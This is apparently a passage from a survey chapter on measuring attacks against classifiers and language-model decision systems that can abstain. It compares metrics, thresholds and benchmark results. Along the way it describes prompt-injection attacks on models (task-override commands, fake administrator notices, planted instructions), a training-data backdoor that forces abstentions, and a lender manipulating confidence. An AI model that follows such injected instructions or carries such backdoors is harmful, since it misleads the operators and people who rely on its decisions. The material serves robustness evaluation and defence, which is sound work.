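The margin rule abstains near decision boundaries, but the two errors conflict wherever the classifier abstains. Al Makdah and colleagues proved that if the decision boundaries stay fixed, extending the abstention region always raises natural error and lowers adversarial error.

Their proof covers two classes, 0 and 1, which make up shares $p_0$ and $p_1$ of the inputs. Let $\phi_0$ and $\phi_1$ be the probability densities of unattacked inputs from each class, and $\tilde\phi_0$ and $\tilde\phi_1$ the densities after an attack. Suppose the operator adds a new area to the abstain region. Call the part where the classifier used to answer "0" $V_0$, and the part where it used to answer "1" $V_1$. Then

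$$\begin{aligned}
\text{rise in natural error} &= p_0\int_{V_0}\phi_0\,dx + p_1\int_{V_1}\phi_1\,dx,\\
\text{fall in adversarial error} &= p_0\int_{V_1}\tilde\phi_0\,dx + p_1\int_{V_0}\tilde\phi_1\,dx.
\end{aligned}$$

Natural error rises only because the classifier now abstains on ordinary inputs it used to get right, and adversarial error falls because it now abstains on attacked inputs it used to get wrong. (The published proof swaps the two areas in the second expression, which doesn't affect the result.) Each change is greater than zero only if the new abstention area contains some inputs of the relevant kind. The number of wrong answers on ordinary inputs cannot increase.

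The formula for the fall also assumes that the attacked inputs stay the same when the abstain region grows. A real attacker would respond by aiming for the wrong answers that remain. This can't raise the worst-case adversarial error, because any attack that succeeds with the larger abstain region would also have succeeded with the smaller one. But it can cancel the improvement, leaving the operator with the same adversarial error and more abstentions on ordinary inputs.

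The theorem doesn't apply to two classifiers with different boundaries, so a CARL network can dominate the margin rule at 4/255. It also doesn't imply that all abstain regions with the same natural error give the same adversarial error. Al Makdah and colleagues give a one-dimensional example in which the two classes have exponential distributions with rates 1.5 and 0.5, and an attack changes the rates to 1.2 and 0.7. With the boundary that minimizes natural error, the natural error is 31% and the adversarial error is 40%. If the operator accepts a natural error of 45%, abstaining only to the right of the boundary lowers the adversarial error to 29.4%, abstaining only to the left lowers it to 28.0%, and the best region, which extends to both sides, lowers it to 26.7%.

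As a check with more than two classes, Al Makdah and colleagues trained four classifiers on the MNIST digits, each with a different limit on how quickly its output could change with the input. As they raised the confidence threshold from 0.5 to 1, natural error rose and adversarial error fell for all four. This is weak evidence for the theorem, since raising a threshold over a fixed set of perturbed images can only turn answers into abstentions.

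The check is more useful as a warning against comparing classifiers at the same threshold. At a threshold of 0.95, the classifier with the loosest limit abstained on only about a tenth of the input space. For the classifier with the tightest limit, that share rose almost linearly from zero at a threshold of 0.5 to the whole space at 1, so it would be near nine tenths at 0.95.

### Comparing at the same false rejection rate

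To compare classifiers fairly, researchers usually give each one its own threshold, set so that all of them reject the same share of clean inputs. In *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019) set the threshold so that the classifier would reject at most 1% of the clean inputs it classified correctly. They chose it without using adversarial examples, then measured robust error.

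Stutz and colleagues' false rejection rate differs slightly from the rate over all unattacked inputs, because it ignores abstentions on inputs that the classifier would have got wrong. If a classifier would be right on 90% of inputs, and it abstains on 1% of those and half of the rest, its rate is 1% by their definition but 5.9% over all inputs. Their definition has the advantage of not penalising a classifier for abstaining when it would have been wrong, but an operator who has to staff a review queue needs the rate over all inputs.

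Chen and colleagues used the same definition to compare confidence thresholds with a version of the margin rule, which searches for a nearby change of answer with 10 or 20 steps of PGD. They allowed a rejection rate of 1% on MNIST and 5% on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Both rules used networks trained on perturbed images in the standard way, and the attacks took account of each rule. The resulting robust errors with detection were:

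| Images | Radius | Confidence threshold | Margin rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 8.4% | 3.9% |
| SVHN | 8/255 | 53.9% | 44.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 50.0% | 43.3% |

The training method and rejection rate are the same within each row, so the better score should reflect a better choice of which inputs to reject. The margin threshold on CIFAR-10 was about 1.4/255, much less than the 4/255 at which Laidlaw and Feizi's classifier rejected 30% of ordinary photographs.

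Fixing the rejection rate doesn't correct for a weak attack. Stutz and colleagues' method trains a network to become less confident as a perturbation grows, until at the full radius it assigns every class the same probability. They tested it with seven attacks for each type of perturbation. Chen and colleagues compared it with other methods on CIFAR-10 and found that it had the highest robust error with detection, 72.3%, which they attributed to their stronger attacks.

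A fixed rejection rate doesn't equalise natural error either. If two classifiers each reject 5% of ordinary inputs, but one misclassifies a further 3% and the other a further 20%, their natural errors are 8% and 25%. Comparing only their adversarial errors would not show that difference.

### Detection at one radius and classification at half of it

None of this helps to compare an abstaining classifier with one that always answers, whose rejection rate is zero by design. For that comparison, an evaluator can use Tramèr's construction, described earlier, to turn the abstaining classifier into one that always answers. If the abstaining classifier has natural error $\alpha$ and robust error with detection $\beta$ at radius $\epsilon$, the new classifier has natural error at most $\alpha$ and standard robust error at most $\beta$ at radius $\epsilon/2$.

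When the old classifier abstains, the new one searches within $\epsilon/2$ for an input that the old one answers. If it finds none, it picks a class at random.

If an attacker who moves an input by at most $\epsilon/2$ fools the new classifier, the old one must either give a wrong answer somewhere within $\epsilon$ of the original input or abstain on the original input. Both count as failures in the old classifier's robust error with detection, so the new classifier fails on no more inputs than the old one. The same argument works for a single target class. If an attacker can make the new classifier return the target by moving an input at most $\epsilon/2$, the old one either returns the target somewhere within $\epsilon$ of the original input or abstains on the original input. Tramèr compares the construction to error-correcting codes, in which a code that can detect some number of errors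 can correct half as many.

Conversely, a classifier that always answers and has a standard robust error of $\beta$ at $\epsilon/2$ can be converted into an abstaining classifier with a robust error with detection of at most $\beta$ at $\epsilon$. The new classifier abstains whenever the original classifier gives a different answer somewhere within $\epsilon/2$ of the input. This is the margin rule at half the attacker's radius, the threshold that was also best above. In this direction ordinary accuracy falls, because the new classifier also abstains on every unattacked input within $\epsilon/2$ of a boundary.

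The search in the first construction is too slow to run in practice, so a good detector doesn't prove that a practical classifier of the same quality exists. Tramèr argues that the result should still be taken seriously because researchers don't know how to turn extra computation into robustness. The construction needs no more training data than the detector did, and data seems to be the scarcer resource. On CIFAR-10, existing training methods already reach 100% accuracy on attacked training images and fail only on new ones.

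To check the 14 published detectors mentioned earlier, Tramèr converted each one's claims into a robust accuracy, which is one minus the robust error with detection, and compared it with the best known classifier that always answers, at half the radius. Some of the CIFAR-10 figures are:

| Detector | Distance and radius | Claimed robust accuracy | Best classifier at half the radius |
|---|---|---|---|
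| Miller and colleagues | $L_2$, 2.9 | at least 75% | 30% |
| Raghuram and colleagues | $L_2$, 4.0 | at least 56% | 10% |
| Ma and Liu | $L_\infty$, 4/255 | at least 96% | 85% |
| Roth and colleagues | $L_\infty$, 8/255 | at least 66% | 79% |

The claim in the last row is one of the two that did not imply a record-breaking classifier. Most of the evaluations used fixed attacks that ignored the detector. Raghuram and colleagues adapted their attack, but for their digit detector they allowed a perturbation larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different class. An attacker with that much freedom can replace the digit with one from another class, so the detector could score well only if the attack was poor.

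The figures are minimums because Tramèr had to add up each detector's separate error rates, and the sum may count an image more than once. For the second row, the classifier's ordinary error was 5%, the detector missed up to 19% of attacks, and it flagged up to 20% of clean images. Subtracting these from 100% leaves at least 56%.

As predicted, detectors with a mathematical guarantee have about the same robust accuracy as certified classifiers at half the radius. The best certified detector that Tramèr considered had a robust accuracy of 37% at 8/255, and the best certified classifier had 39% at 4/255. At twice those radii, the figures were 32% and 33%. Chen and colleagues' margin rule also passes the test, because its robust accuracy of 56.7% at 8/255 is well below the roughly 79% that the best classifier reached at 4/255. Passing shows only that the reported accuracy isn't implausibly high,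 and the attack used to measure it may still have been too weak.

### Setting the threshold and reporting the curve

An evaluator should set the threshold using clean inputs that are neither in the training data nor among the inputs to be attacked. For a false rejection rate of 5%, the evaluator sorts these clean inputs by the classifier's confidence and puts the threshold just above the lowest 5%. Chen and colleagues kept back 1,000 test images for this. With 1,000 inputs, a measured rate of 5% has a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points, so the evaluator should measure the rate again on the clean versions of the inputs to be attacked and report it. A network with an "abstain" class has no confidence threshold, but adding a constant to its abstain score before picking the highest score has a similar effect.

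The threshold should stay fixed during the attack, and the attacker should know its value. If the evaluator adjusts it after seeing which attacked inputs got through, the threshold will suit that attack and may fail against the next one. The evaluator could also easily pick, even unintentionally, the setting that makes a favoured classifier look best.

A single threshold gives only one pair of natural and adversarial errors, and another classifier may do better at a different rejection rate. The evaluator should repeat the test at several rates, such as 1%, 5%, 10% and 20%, and plot adversarial error against natural error. (The robustness curve that Chen and colleagues recommend instead varies the perturbation size up to which an abstention counts as an error.) If one classifier's curve lies below another's throughout, it is better at every level of natural error tested. If the curves cross,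 the choice depends on how much natural error the operator can accept.

The evaluator has to rerun the attack for every point on the curve, because an attack that stops at a confidence of 0.8 may leave images just short of a threshold of 0.9. Reusing the old images would make the curve fall too steeply and exaggerate the benefit of abstaining. The evaluator should also publish the numbers plotted on the curve. Tramèr had to leave out detectors whose developers reported only the area under a curve, because the area gives no useful limit on robust error at any particular threshold.

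## How the measure changes which model or attack looks stronger

Which of two models looks safer can depend on the measure, even when both face the same attacks. The 2026 studies of decision models show this well because several report more than one result for each attack. Hu and colleagues report the widest range of measures.

### How one benchmark counts its attacks

Their benchmark has 862 questions from 71 scenarios, including customer support and content moderation. The model answers yes or no to 334 questions, chooses from a list for 357, and gives a rating for 171. Of the twelve attack methods, three reword the input, three add background, opinions or flawed arguments, and three insert a command. The other three reorder the options or the evidence, or add wrong options that closely resemble the correct one.

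For most methods, a separate language model edited the question and used Jev's responses to revise the edits until Jev's answer changed or the query limit was reached. Hu and colleagues sent each edited question that passed their review to Jev three times and counted the attack as successful if at least two of the answers were wrong. By this measure, the attacks flipped 46.3% of Jev's correct decisions.

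The test with the 0.8 confidence gate covers fewer questions. Jev returns no confidence for yes/no questions, so this test uses only list and rating questions that Jev had answered correctly and confidently before the attack. The share of attacked requests that ended in a wrong automated action was 46.3% without the gate and 13.8% with it, but this difference is partly due to the change of questions.

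The researchers then sent the same edited questions to eight open models, without searching for new edits.

### Kev-4B and StartLux Instant

Two of these models, each with about 4 billion parameters, change places several times depending on the measure:

| Measure | Kev-4B | StartLux Instant | Looks stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions flipped to any wrong answer | 41.7% | 39.4% | StartLux Instant |
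| Correct decisions flipped to the target | 51.4% | 58.1% | Kev-4B |
| Wrong automated actions | 2.5% | 17.9% | Kev-4B |
| Cases sent to a person | 49.0% | 29.3% | StartLux Instant |
| Wrong actions plus cases sent to a person | 51.5% | 47.2% | StartLux Instant |

Kev-4B's confidence drops under attack, so the gate stops nearly all of its wrong answers and many of its correct ones. StartLux Instant's answers pass the gate more often, but a quarter of those that pass are wrong.

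The last row counts a case sent to a person the same as a wrong action. Suppose instead that a wrong action costs 1 and a review costs $r$. The average cost per attacked request is then $0.025 + 0.490r$ for Kev-4B and $0.179 + 0.293r$ for StartLux Instant, so Kev-4B has the lower cost when $r$ is below about 0.78. Since a review usually costs much less than the mistake it prevents, most operators with a gate at 0.8 should prefer Kev-4B on these figures, even though StartLux Instant is ahead in the first and last rows.

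The rows have different denominators. Targeted success is higher than overall success for both models, which would be impossible if both were measured on the same inputs. The targeted figure covers only list questions, attacked with the six methods that have a target. The overall figure also includes weak methods such as reordering the options, which flipped 3.0% of Kev-4B's correct decisions and 0.6% of StartLux Instant's. The gate figures cover only decisions that were correct and confident before the attack, and this set differs between the models.

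None of the rows reports adversarial error, because the targeted row doesn't account for the gate and the gate rows include any wrong answer, not just the target. Every confident target answer is also a confident wrong answer, so at most 2.5% of requests in the gate test ended in a confident target answer for Kev-4B, and at most 17.9% did for StartLux Instant.

The first row is also the least certain. The 95% intervals are 41.7% ± 3.3 points and 39.4% ± 2.6 points, so the two models may be equally easy to flip. Comparing them only on questions that both answer correctly would be more precise. Hu and colleagues compared StartLux Instant and a version with added reasoning this way, and found a difference of 2.6 points with an interval of 1.1 to 4.0.

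The gap in wrong automated actions is too wide to be due to chance, but it may depend on the attack. The search targeted only Jev, and on list questions it could stop once a wrong option led the correct one by 0.1 in probability. With two options, that means 0.55 against 0.45, but the gate requires 0.9. An attacker who knew about the gate would keep searching past that point, and one who wanted to fool Kev-4B would search against Kev-4B. Kev-4B's 2.5% is therefore a lower bound, and this test doesn't show how far a dedicated attack would raise it.

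Applying the same threshold to every model also favours some of them. Raising Jev's threshold from 0.8 to 0.99 cut its wrong automated actions from 13.8% of attacked requests to about 3%. It still answered 37.7% of those requests and got 7.9% of its answers wrong. Its rate of wrong actions was then close to Kev-4B's at 0.8, although Kev-4B answered more requests (51.0%). Ranking the two models only by wrong actions at 0.8 would therefore exaggerate how much safer Kev-4B is.

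A model can also score well because it was inaccurate before any attack. The researchers suggest two example limits for a service: at most 10% wrong automated actions and at least 60% of answers automated. Of Jev and the eight open models, only CLM meets both. But CLM answers only 51.3% of the questions correctly without an attack, and the gate test uses only those questions. StartLux Instant exceeds the 10% limit, yet it answers 55.8% of questions correctly under attack, more than CLM does without one.

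### Attacks that change places

The order of the attacks depends on the measure as well. For Jev, multiplying coverage by selective risk gives the wrong automated actions that each method caused:

| Attack on Jev | Correct decisions flipped | Wrong automated actions | Cases sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command to override the task | 92.0% | 41.3% | 57.9% |
| Fake administrator notice | 86.1% | 30.7% | 67.9% |
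| Flawed argument | 77.2% | 27.2% | 66.7% |
| Reordered evidence | 72.0% | 45.8% | 41.7% |
| Third party's opinion | 57.5% | 15.3% | 62.8% |
| Character edits | 24.1% | 7.3% | 27.3% |
| Command attached to a wrong option | 21.1% | 0.8% | 55.2% |

The attack that reorders the evidence ranks fourth by flipped decisions but first by wrong automated actions. This change in rank is weakly supported, because only 25 questions were eligible for the attack and the interval for its flip rate runs from 33% to 100%.

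The last two rows are based on more questions. Character edits and a command attached to a wrong option flip similar shares of decisions, but the character edits cause about nine times as many wrong automated actions, while the attached command sends twice as many cases to a person. The attached command is therefore almost useless to someone who wants a fraudulent claim approved without review.

The attached command's one advantage is speed. A successful search took a median of 20 queries, compared with 578 for character edits. An evaluator who allowed only 100 queries per question would probably have found far fewer successful character edits, and might have ranked them below the attached command by flipped decisions.

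*S1-EC* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares attacks on a later version, Jev 1.14, by success rate and by how often they succeed with high confidence. In one test, the model judges from records of AI agents at work whether their behaviour is risky. FlipJev, which adds a general-purpose suffix, succeeded on 31.3% of tasks, and JevOut, which adds natural-sounding context, succeeded on 23.1%. Counting only confident wrong answers, JevOut was slightly ahead, by 11.3% to 9.7%. The paper's own attack led by a wide margin on both measures, with 65.1% and 41.5%.

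### Reaching every wrong answer

Birur and colleagues designed their study to measure how much choice an attacker has, which neither flipped decisions nor wrong automated actions show. They work for Enkrypt AI, an AI security business within the software company Anaconda, so they have a commercial interest in the subject.

The attacks targeted every wrong answer for each of the 240 records, which come from 16 tasks, such as routing complaints and classifying contract clauses. The seven models are two versions of Jev, OpenAI's gpt-6-luna, Cloudflare's clef, and three models that run on the operator's own computer. A separate search against each model used up to 256 calls for each pair of record and target, and an attack counted as successful only if a fresh call confirmed it. Successful attacks took a median of 17 to 72 calls, depending on the model.

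The last two columns of the results count only records that the model answered correctly before the attack. The accuracy lost is in percentage points of all 240 records, and a record counts as lost if the attacker could force at least one wrong answer.

| Model | Correct before | Accuracy lost | Target reached | Every wrong answer reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.14 | 99.2% | 59.6 | 31.6% | 20.2% |
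| Jev 1.13 | 98.3% | 63.3 | 36.6% | 21.9% |
| strands-2B | 90.4% | 79.6 | 57.3% | 39.6% |
| clef | 95.4% | 86.7 | 69.1% | 37.6% |
| decider-4b | 90.8% | 82.5 | 78.9% | 58.5% |
| gpt-6-luna | 95.0% | 93.3 | 88.2% | 77.2% |
| GLiNER2.5 | 65.0% | 65.0 | 99.4% | 98.1% |

The accuracy column makes GLiNER2.5 look like the third most robust model, although the attacker reached the target in almost every attempt. Its accuracy was only 65% before the attack, so the drop to zero was 65 points.

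The ranking of strands-2B and clef also depends on the measure. By targeted success, strands-2B is 12 points better. By the share of records on which every wrong answer is reachable, clef is 2 points better, which is too small a difference to mean much. The rankings differ because targeted success gives more weight to records with many wrong answers, where strands-2B is stronger. On records with five or more wrong answers, the attacker could reach all of them on 13 of 102 records for strands-2B and 27 of 103 for clef. On records with two, the attacker could reach both on 33 of 38 records for strands-2B but only 21 of 44 for clef.

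Counting full control can also make the same improvement look much larger. When gpt-6-luna was attacked through the ordinary chat interface instead of OpenAI's interface for decisions, targeted success fell by 12 points, from 88.2% to 76.5%, but full control fell by 32 points, from 77.2% to 45.2%. Full control falls further because the attacker must reach every wrong answer on a record. Roughly, if a record has four wrong answers and the attacker reaches each one independently, the chance of reaching all four is $0.882^4$, or about 61%, through the decision interface and $0.765^4$, or about 34%, through chat. Real successes aren't independent, but requiring all of them still magnifies a modest difference.

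### Hijacked answers that pass a threshold

Birur and colleagues also tested a threshold of 0.85 on the probability of the returned answer. Among pairs where the model's original answer was correct and reached the threshold, they counted how often the attacker could replace that answer with a target answer that also reached the threshold. Of the published figures for decision models discussed here, these are the closest to adversarial error with a gate.

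With a threshold, the attacker succeeded on only 0.3% to 4.9% of the confident decisions for both versions of Jev, strands-2B and clef. The rate was about one in five for decider-4b and gpt-6-luna, and nearly nine in ten for GLiNER2.5. Without a threshold, clef looks only somewhat stronger than decider-4b, with targeted success rates of 69.1% and 78.9% respectively. With the threshold, the attacker succeeds at least four times as often against decider-4b as against clef.

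Like Kev-4B's, these figures are lower bounds, because the search could stop once the target was about 1.2 times as probable as the runner-up. With two options, a search could therefore end at a probability of 0.55, although an answer at 0.55 would go to a person. The threshold may protect clef less well than these figures suggest against an attacker who continues until the target reaches 0.85.

Testing only confident decisions also affects models differently, making Jev look better and changing little for gpt-6-luna. Jev's confident decisions were much harder to change than its doubtful ones. When the researchers divided the pairs into quarters by how far the correct answer led before the attack, targeted success against Jev fell from 62% in the quarter with the smallest lead to 21% in the quarter with the largest. For gpt-6-luna, it was between 84% and 92% in every quarter.

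### What a target-only measure can hide

So far, counting only confident target answers has mostly removed successes that would not help the attacker, but it can also hide a real weakness. CLM has the lowest targeted success of the twelve models that Hu and colleagues tested, at 24.3%. But when they added wrong options that resembled the correct one, CLM changed 60.6% of its correct decisions, and another model, jevhome-E, changed 83.9%. The targeted figure leaves this attack out because it has no target. The two percentages rest on a small number of questions, since the review had removed most of the added options as invalid, but they are far higher than Jev's 8.3%.

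The two measures sometimes agree. Lan and colleagues planted fixed texts that ask for one particular wrong answer, then counted how often models gave any wrong answer and how often they gave the requested one. For six models, the rate of requested answers was only 4 to 7 points below the rate of all wrong answers, and both rates put the models in the same order. The gap was small because most of the wrong answers were the requested ones.

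*Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) is an older example of a defence for image classifiers whose claim rested on targeted attacks alone. The defence trains a network to give similar scores to an image and its attacked version. On ImageNet, with a radius of 16/255, the paper reported 27.9% accuracy under attack, compared with 3.9% for training on a mixture of clean and attacked images without the pairing, and 1.5% for the best earlier method.

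All of their ImageNet attacks aimed at a random class or the class the network considered least likely. They left out untargeted attacks because these can succeed by making the network confuse two very similar breeds of dog, which is hardly a meaningful failure. That is a sensible reason to treat targeted attacks as more serious, but the 27.9% doesn't show how the network would do against an attacker who would accept any wrong class. It isn't an adversarial error either, since the other 72.1% of images may have ended in the target class or in a different wrong class.

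Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked the released network again at the same radius. Under their targeted attack, the network predicted the randomly chosen target class on 98.6% of images and the correct class on 0.6%, so it predicted another wrong class on about 0.8%. Under an untargeted attack, it classified 0.1% of images correctly.

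The targeted attack exposed the weakness once it ran for longer. Kannan and colleagues had used at most 10 steps, while Engstrom and colleagues allowed up to 1,000, so the 27.9% was misleading mainly because the original attack was too short. Kannan and colleagues told them that the published results came from different, unreleased networks, so the new results refute the claim only for the released network. Even if the 27.9% had held up, Engstrom and colleagues argue, a defence that withstands only targeted attacks offers less protection than one that withstands untargeted attacks.

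The gap can be very large when the attack is limited, as in Tariolle and Yger's test of random targets on a standard ImageNet network. An evaluator who reports adversarial error for random targets should therefore also run an untargeted attack and publish its result alongside.

### Why rates from different studies don't compare

Several of these studies attacked Jev 1.13, and their success rates look as if they could go in one ranking. They answer different questions:

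| Study | Permitted changes | Search | Target | Success against Jev 1.13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | One kind of edit to the input or the options | 64 to 1,024 queries per question | A chosen wrong answer for six methods, any for the other six | 46.3%, any wrong answer |
| Birur and colleagues | Text at the end of one field | Up to 256 calls per target | Every wrong answer in turn | 36.6%, target only |
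| Lan and colleagues | One of four fixed texts, in the input or the instructions | None | One wrong answer per question | 49.6%, target only, in any of eight attempts |
| Wang and colleagues | One passage next to the untrusted text | None on the tested task | Any wrong answer | 63.5% of all tasks, any wrong answer |

An attack's measured success depends on the search budget and on whether the search ran against the tested model. On 465 question-method pairs, Hu and colleagues flipped 13.1% of decisions with a single proposed edit and 43.2% with a full search. When Birur and colleagues replayed texts found through OpenAI's decision interface in chat, 28.0% reached the target, compared with 76.5% for a new search against chat. The open models in Hu and colleagues' benchmark faced only replayed edits, so their flip rates aren't comparable with Jev's.

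The ranking of models can reverse depending on which edits the attacker may make. Lan and colleagues tested 30 models with text edits that preserve the meaning, and GLiNER2.5 had the lowest error rate, at 11.4%. When the text contained planted instructions, it gave the attacker's answer 55.3% of the time. Birur and colleagues let the added text state the target openly and ran the attack search against each model, and GLiNER2.5 was the weakest of the seven.

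Checking whether edits preserve the correct answer can also change which model looks stronger. In another test by Lan and colleagues, edits built against Jev fooled a model called Bosun on 38.9% of questions, the lowest rate of six models. They then counted a success only if two other language models could still recover the original answer from the edited text. Bosun's rate fell to 22.5%, but this was the second highest of the six because most of the other models' rates fell much further.

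The choice of target makes some attacks easier than others. JevOut targets the wrong answer to which the model already gives the highest probability, while Birur and colleagues also had to reach the least probable wrong answers. They report that published success rates range from 1.8–3.5% in Wu and Lim's agent scenarios to 61–73% for JevOut. They warn that such gaps can't be attributed to the search method alone, because the permitted edits and budgets also differ.

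Even the thresholds have to be converted before they can be compared. Hu and colleagues set theirs at 0.8 on Jev's confidence scale, while Birur and colleagues used a probability of 0.85. The two are equivalent only when a question has four options.

It is hard to say whether Jev 1.14 is safer than Jev 1.13. Birur and colleagues found 107 record-target pairs on which their attack worked only against the older version and 57 on which it worked only against the newer one, which favours the newer version. Wang and colleagues got the opposite result on tasks from the benchmark by Lan and colleagues, where attacks succeeded on 70.5% of tasks for the newer version and 63.5% for the older. But the newer version had answered 89% of the tasks correctly before the attack and the older one 84%, so there were more correct answers for the attack to overturn. As a share of those correct answers, the success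 rates are about 79% for the newer version and 76% for the older, a smaller gap.

The order changes again when only wrong answers given with high confidence are counted. The newer version gives them on 48.0% of all tasks and the older version on 49.5%, or about 54% and 59% of the answers that were correct at first. An operator considering the upgrade should run the same search against both versions, using the tasks and confidence gate that the service will use.

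## Should an abstention count as a success for the attacker?

An abstention should usually not count as a success for a targeted attack, because the attacker wanted one particular wrong answer and didn't get it. In the invented run of 1,000 inputs, 150 ended in the target class and 350 in an abstention, so counting both would give a success rate of 50% instead of 15%. But abstentions can also do harm, and some attackers aim only to cause them.

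### How abstentions inflate an attack

Counting every abstention as a success is sound if the attacker gains from abstentions, like the spammer whose messages get through when the filter abstains. Otherwise, it counts mere disruption as success and may include abstentions that the attack didn't cause. In the invented run, the classifier abstained on 120 inputs before the attack and 350 after it, but 90 inputs were in both groups, so only 260 abstentions were new. An evaluator can expose this problem by reporting the abstention rates before and after the attack, here 12% and 35%. The control run described earlier would show how much of the rise is due to the attacker's choice of perturbation.

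An attack also looks stronger if the evaluator divides its successes by the answered inputs alone. That rate helps an operator decide whether to trust an answer, but measuring how often the attack works requires dividing by all attacked inputs. When Hu and colleagues used a flawed argument against Jev, the error rate was 81.6% among the answers that passed the gate and 27.2% among all attacked requests.

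The smaller denominator can be easy to miss in a definition. Stutz and colleagues describe their robust error as the test error on examples that an attacker can modify and still get past the confidence threshold. By that description, an image is left out of the denominator if no version of it passes the threshold. If 200 of 1,000 images are left out and the attacker fools the classifier on 80 of the rest, the robust error is 10%, although the attack succeeded on 8% of all 1,000 images.

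Evaluators may also stress that an attack fooled a classifier that "could have abstained". The option to abstain makes the attack more impressive only if the classifier sometimes abstains. With two classes and a confidence threshold of 0.5, it never does, because the more probable class always has a probability of at least 0.5.

Chen and colleagues probably found a real classifier that never abstains in practice when they tested RCD, a network with an extra class for rejection, on the MNIST digits. It rejected 0.00% of the clean digits, and its robust error with detection was 13.5% at a radius of 0.3. When they also penalized abstentions on perturbed digits, the total stayed at 13.5% under every penalty they tried, so their attacks seem to have caused almost no abstentions on the remaining digits. Fooling this network is therefore no evidence that an attack can get past a working reject option.

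A false rejection rate above zero shows that a classifier can abstain. The confidence threshold that Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested rejected about 5% of clean images, so their classifier could. A rate of zero doesn't settle this, because an ideal detector would accept every clean input, as would a classifier that never abstains. The evaluator should then show that the rule rejects some other inputs, such as pure noise or images from an attack that wasn't designed to evade it.

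### Abstention as a harm

The case for counting abstentions starts with the cost of whatever happens next. Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021), in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, studied classifiers that work with a certifier, a program that tries to prove that no small perturbation would change the answer. If it finds no proof, the classifier abstains and a fallback takes over. With $A$ for the abstention rate, $u$ for average utility and $c$ for average cost, they write

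$$\begin{aligned}
u_{\text{total}} &= (1-A)\,u_{\text{model}} + A\,u_{\text{fallback}},\\
c_{\text{total}} &= c_{\text{model}} + A\,c_{\text{fallback}}.
\end{aligned}$$

The first formula suits a fallback that gives worse answers, such as a simpler model. The second suits a fallback that uses more resources, such as a person, who takes seconds to make a decision that the model makes in milliseconds.

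An attacker can raise $A$ a great deal. Lorenz and colleagues added 1% more images to the training data of a digit classifier, each with a small white square in one corner and a random label. At a radius of 0.02, the trained classifier abstained on 2.8% of ordinary digits, almost the same as without the attack, but on 66.2% of digits with the white square. If the model is right 95% of the time when it answers and the fallback is right 60% of the time, overall accuracy falls from about 94% to 72%. If the fallback is a person who costs 1,000 times as much as the model, the average cost per digit rises about 23-fold.

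The operator would not have detected the problem from the false rejection rate, because that rate is measured on ordinary inputs. Unlike the attacks discussed so far, this one tampers with the training data, but the formulas apply to any attack that causes abstentions.

Lorenz and colleagues describe two systems where forced abstentions would matter. An attacker might put an inconspicuous sticker on road signs so that every self-driving car that passes them hands control to its driver. Or the attacker might hide a trigger in a software library that many apps use. An app store's malware detector then abstains on all those apps, and human reviewers can't keep up, which delays new releases and security updates. The second attack causes no wrong labels, so its adversarial error is zero.

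An abstention can also harm the person being classified. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) considers a lender that wants to turn away a certain group of applicants without openly refusing them. The lender trains its model to give low-confidence predictions for that group, then uses the low confidence as a reason to put them through a long and demanding review.

The training target gives the correct class a probability of $\beta + (1-\beta)/k$, where $k$ is the number of classes and the lender chooses $\beta$. With two classes and $\beta = 0.2$, this is 0.6. The model still picks the correct class, so an audit of its accuracy finds nothing wrong, but a gate that requires a confidence of 0.8 stops every applicant in the group. Rabanser and colleagues detect the manipulation by comparing the model's confidence with its accuracy. If the model is correct for 95%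 of these applicants but reports a confidence of 60%, someone may have lowered its confidence on purpose. For this lender, "abstain" is the target class, so an evaluator should count an abstention as a success for the attacker.

### Disruption is easier than control

These cases are a poor reason to count abstentions as successes when the attacker wants a particular answer. If the classifier abstains and an examiner then catches the forged claim, the fallback has worked, and counting the abstention as a success for the attacker penalises the operator for having a safeguard.

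Causing an abstention can also be far easier than causing a wrong answer. Chen and colleagues trained networks on perturbed images and tested them with and without the margin rule, which abstains near a decision boundary. The table gives the share of images that withstood the attacks. The attack radius was 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for the other two datasets. In the middle column, an abstention counts as an error only on an unperturbed image.

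| Images | No abstention allowed | Margin rule, abstentions under attack are free | Margin rule, every abstention is an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 89.3% | 95.8% | at most 0.4% |
| SVHN | 52.0% | 62.0% | at most 51.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 48.7% | 57.1% | at most 45.9% |

On the digits, the margin rule looks like an improvement or a complete failure depending on how the evaluator counts abstentions. The rule abstains within 0.1 of a decision boundary. At a radius of 0.4, attacks on the network without the rule succeeded on every test digit, so every digit the network classified correctly lies within 0.4 of a boundary. An attacker with a radius of 0.3 can therefore bring almost any digit close enough to a boundary to make the rule abstain. To get a wrong answer, the attacker has to push the digit more than 0.1 past the boundary, and attacks rarely managed this. An operator who chose between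 the two versions by the last column would remove the rule and accept more wrong answers.

The two harms don't have to share one number. An evaluator can report adversarial error for the target answers and the abstention rate for the disruption, and each operator can then apply their own costs. However, each figure needs its own attack, and one designed to cause abstentions would probably exceed the 35% in the invented run. Chen and colleagues designed such an attack for classifiers with a confidence threshold. It maximises

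$$-\log \max_j p_j(\tilde{x}),$$

which makes the most probable class as improbable as possible. The search that Hu and colleagues ran looks only for wrong answers, so the share of cases that their attacks sent to a person is a by-product, and an attacker who wanted to flood the reviewers could probably do better.

### Charging by the size of the change

Even someone who accepts abstentions under attack might object to a classifier that abstains when an image has barely changed. Chen and colleagues take a middle position and make the cost of an abstention depend on the size of the perturbation. Let $\ell(r)$ be the cost of abstaining on an input that the attacker has moved by a distance $r$. It lies between 0 and 1 and never increases as $r$ grows. Their total robust loss is

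$$L_\epsilon(f;\ell) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}} \max_{\tilde{x}\in\mathcal{B}_\epsilon(x)} \max\Big(\mathbf{1}\{f(\tilde{x})\notin\{y,a\}\},\; \mathbf{1}\{f(\tilde{x})=a\}\,\ell(\|\tilde{x}-x\|)\Big).$$

If the attacker can make the classifier give any wrong answer on an input, the loss is 1. If the attacker can only make it abstain, the loss depends on the smallest perturbation that does so, because that abstention has the highest loss. If the classifier always answers correctly, the loss is 0.

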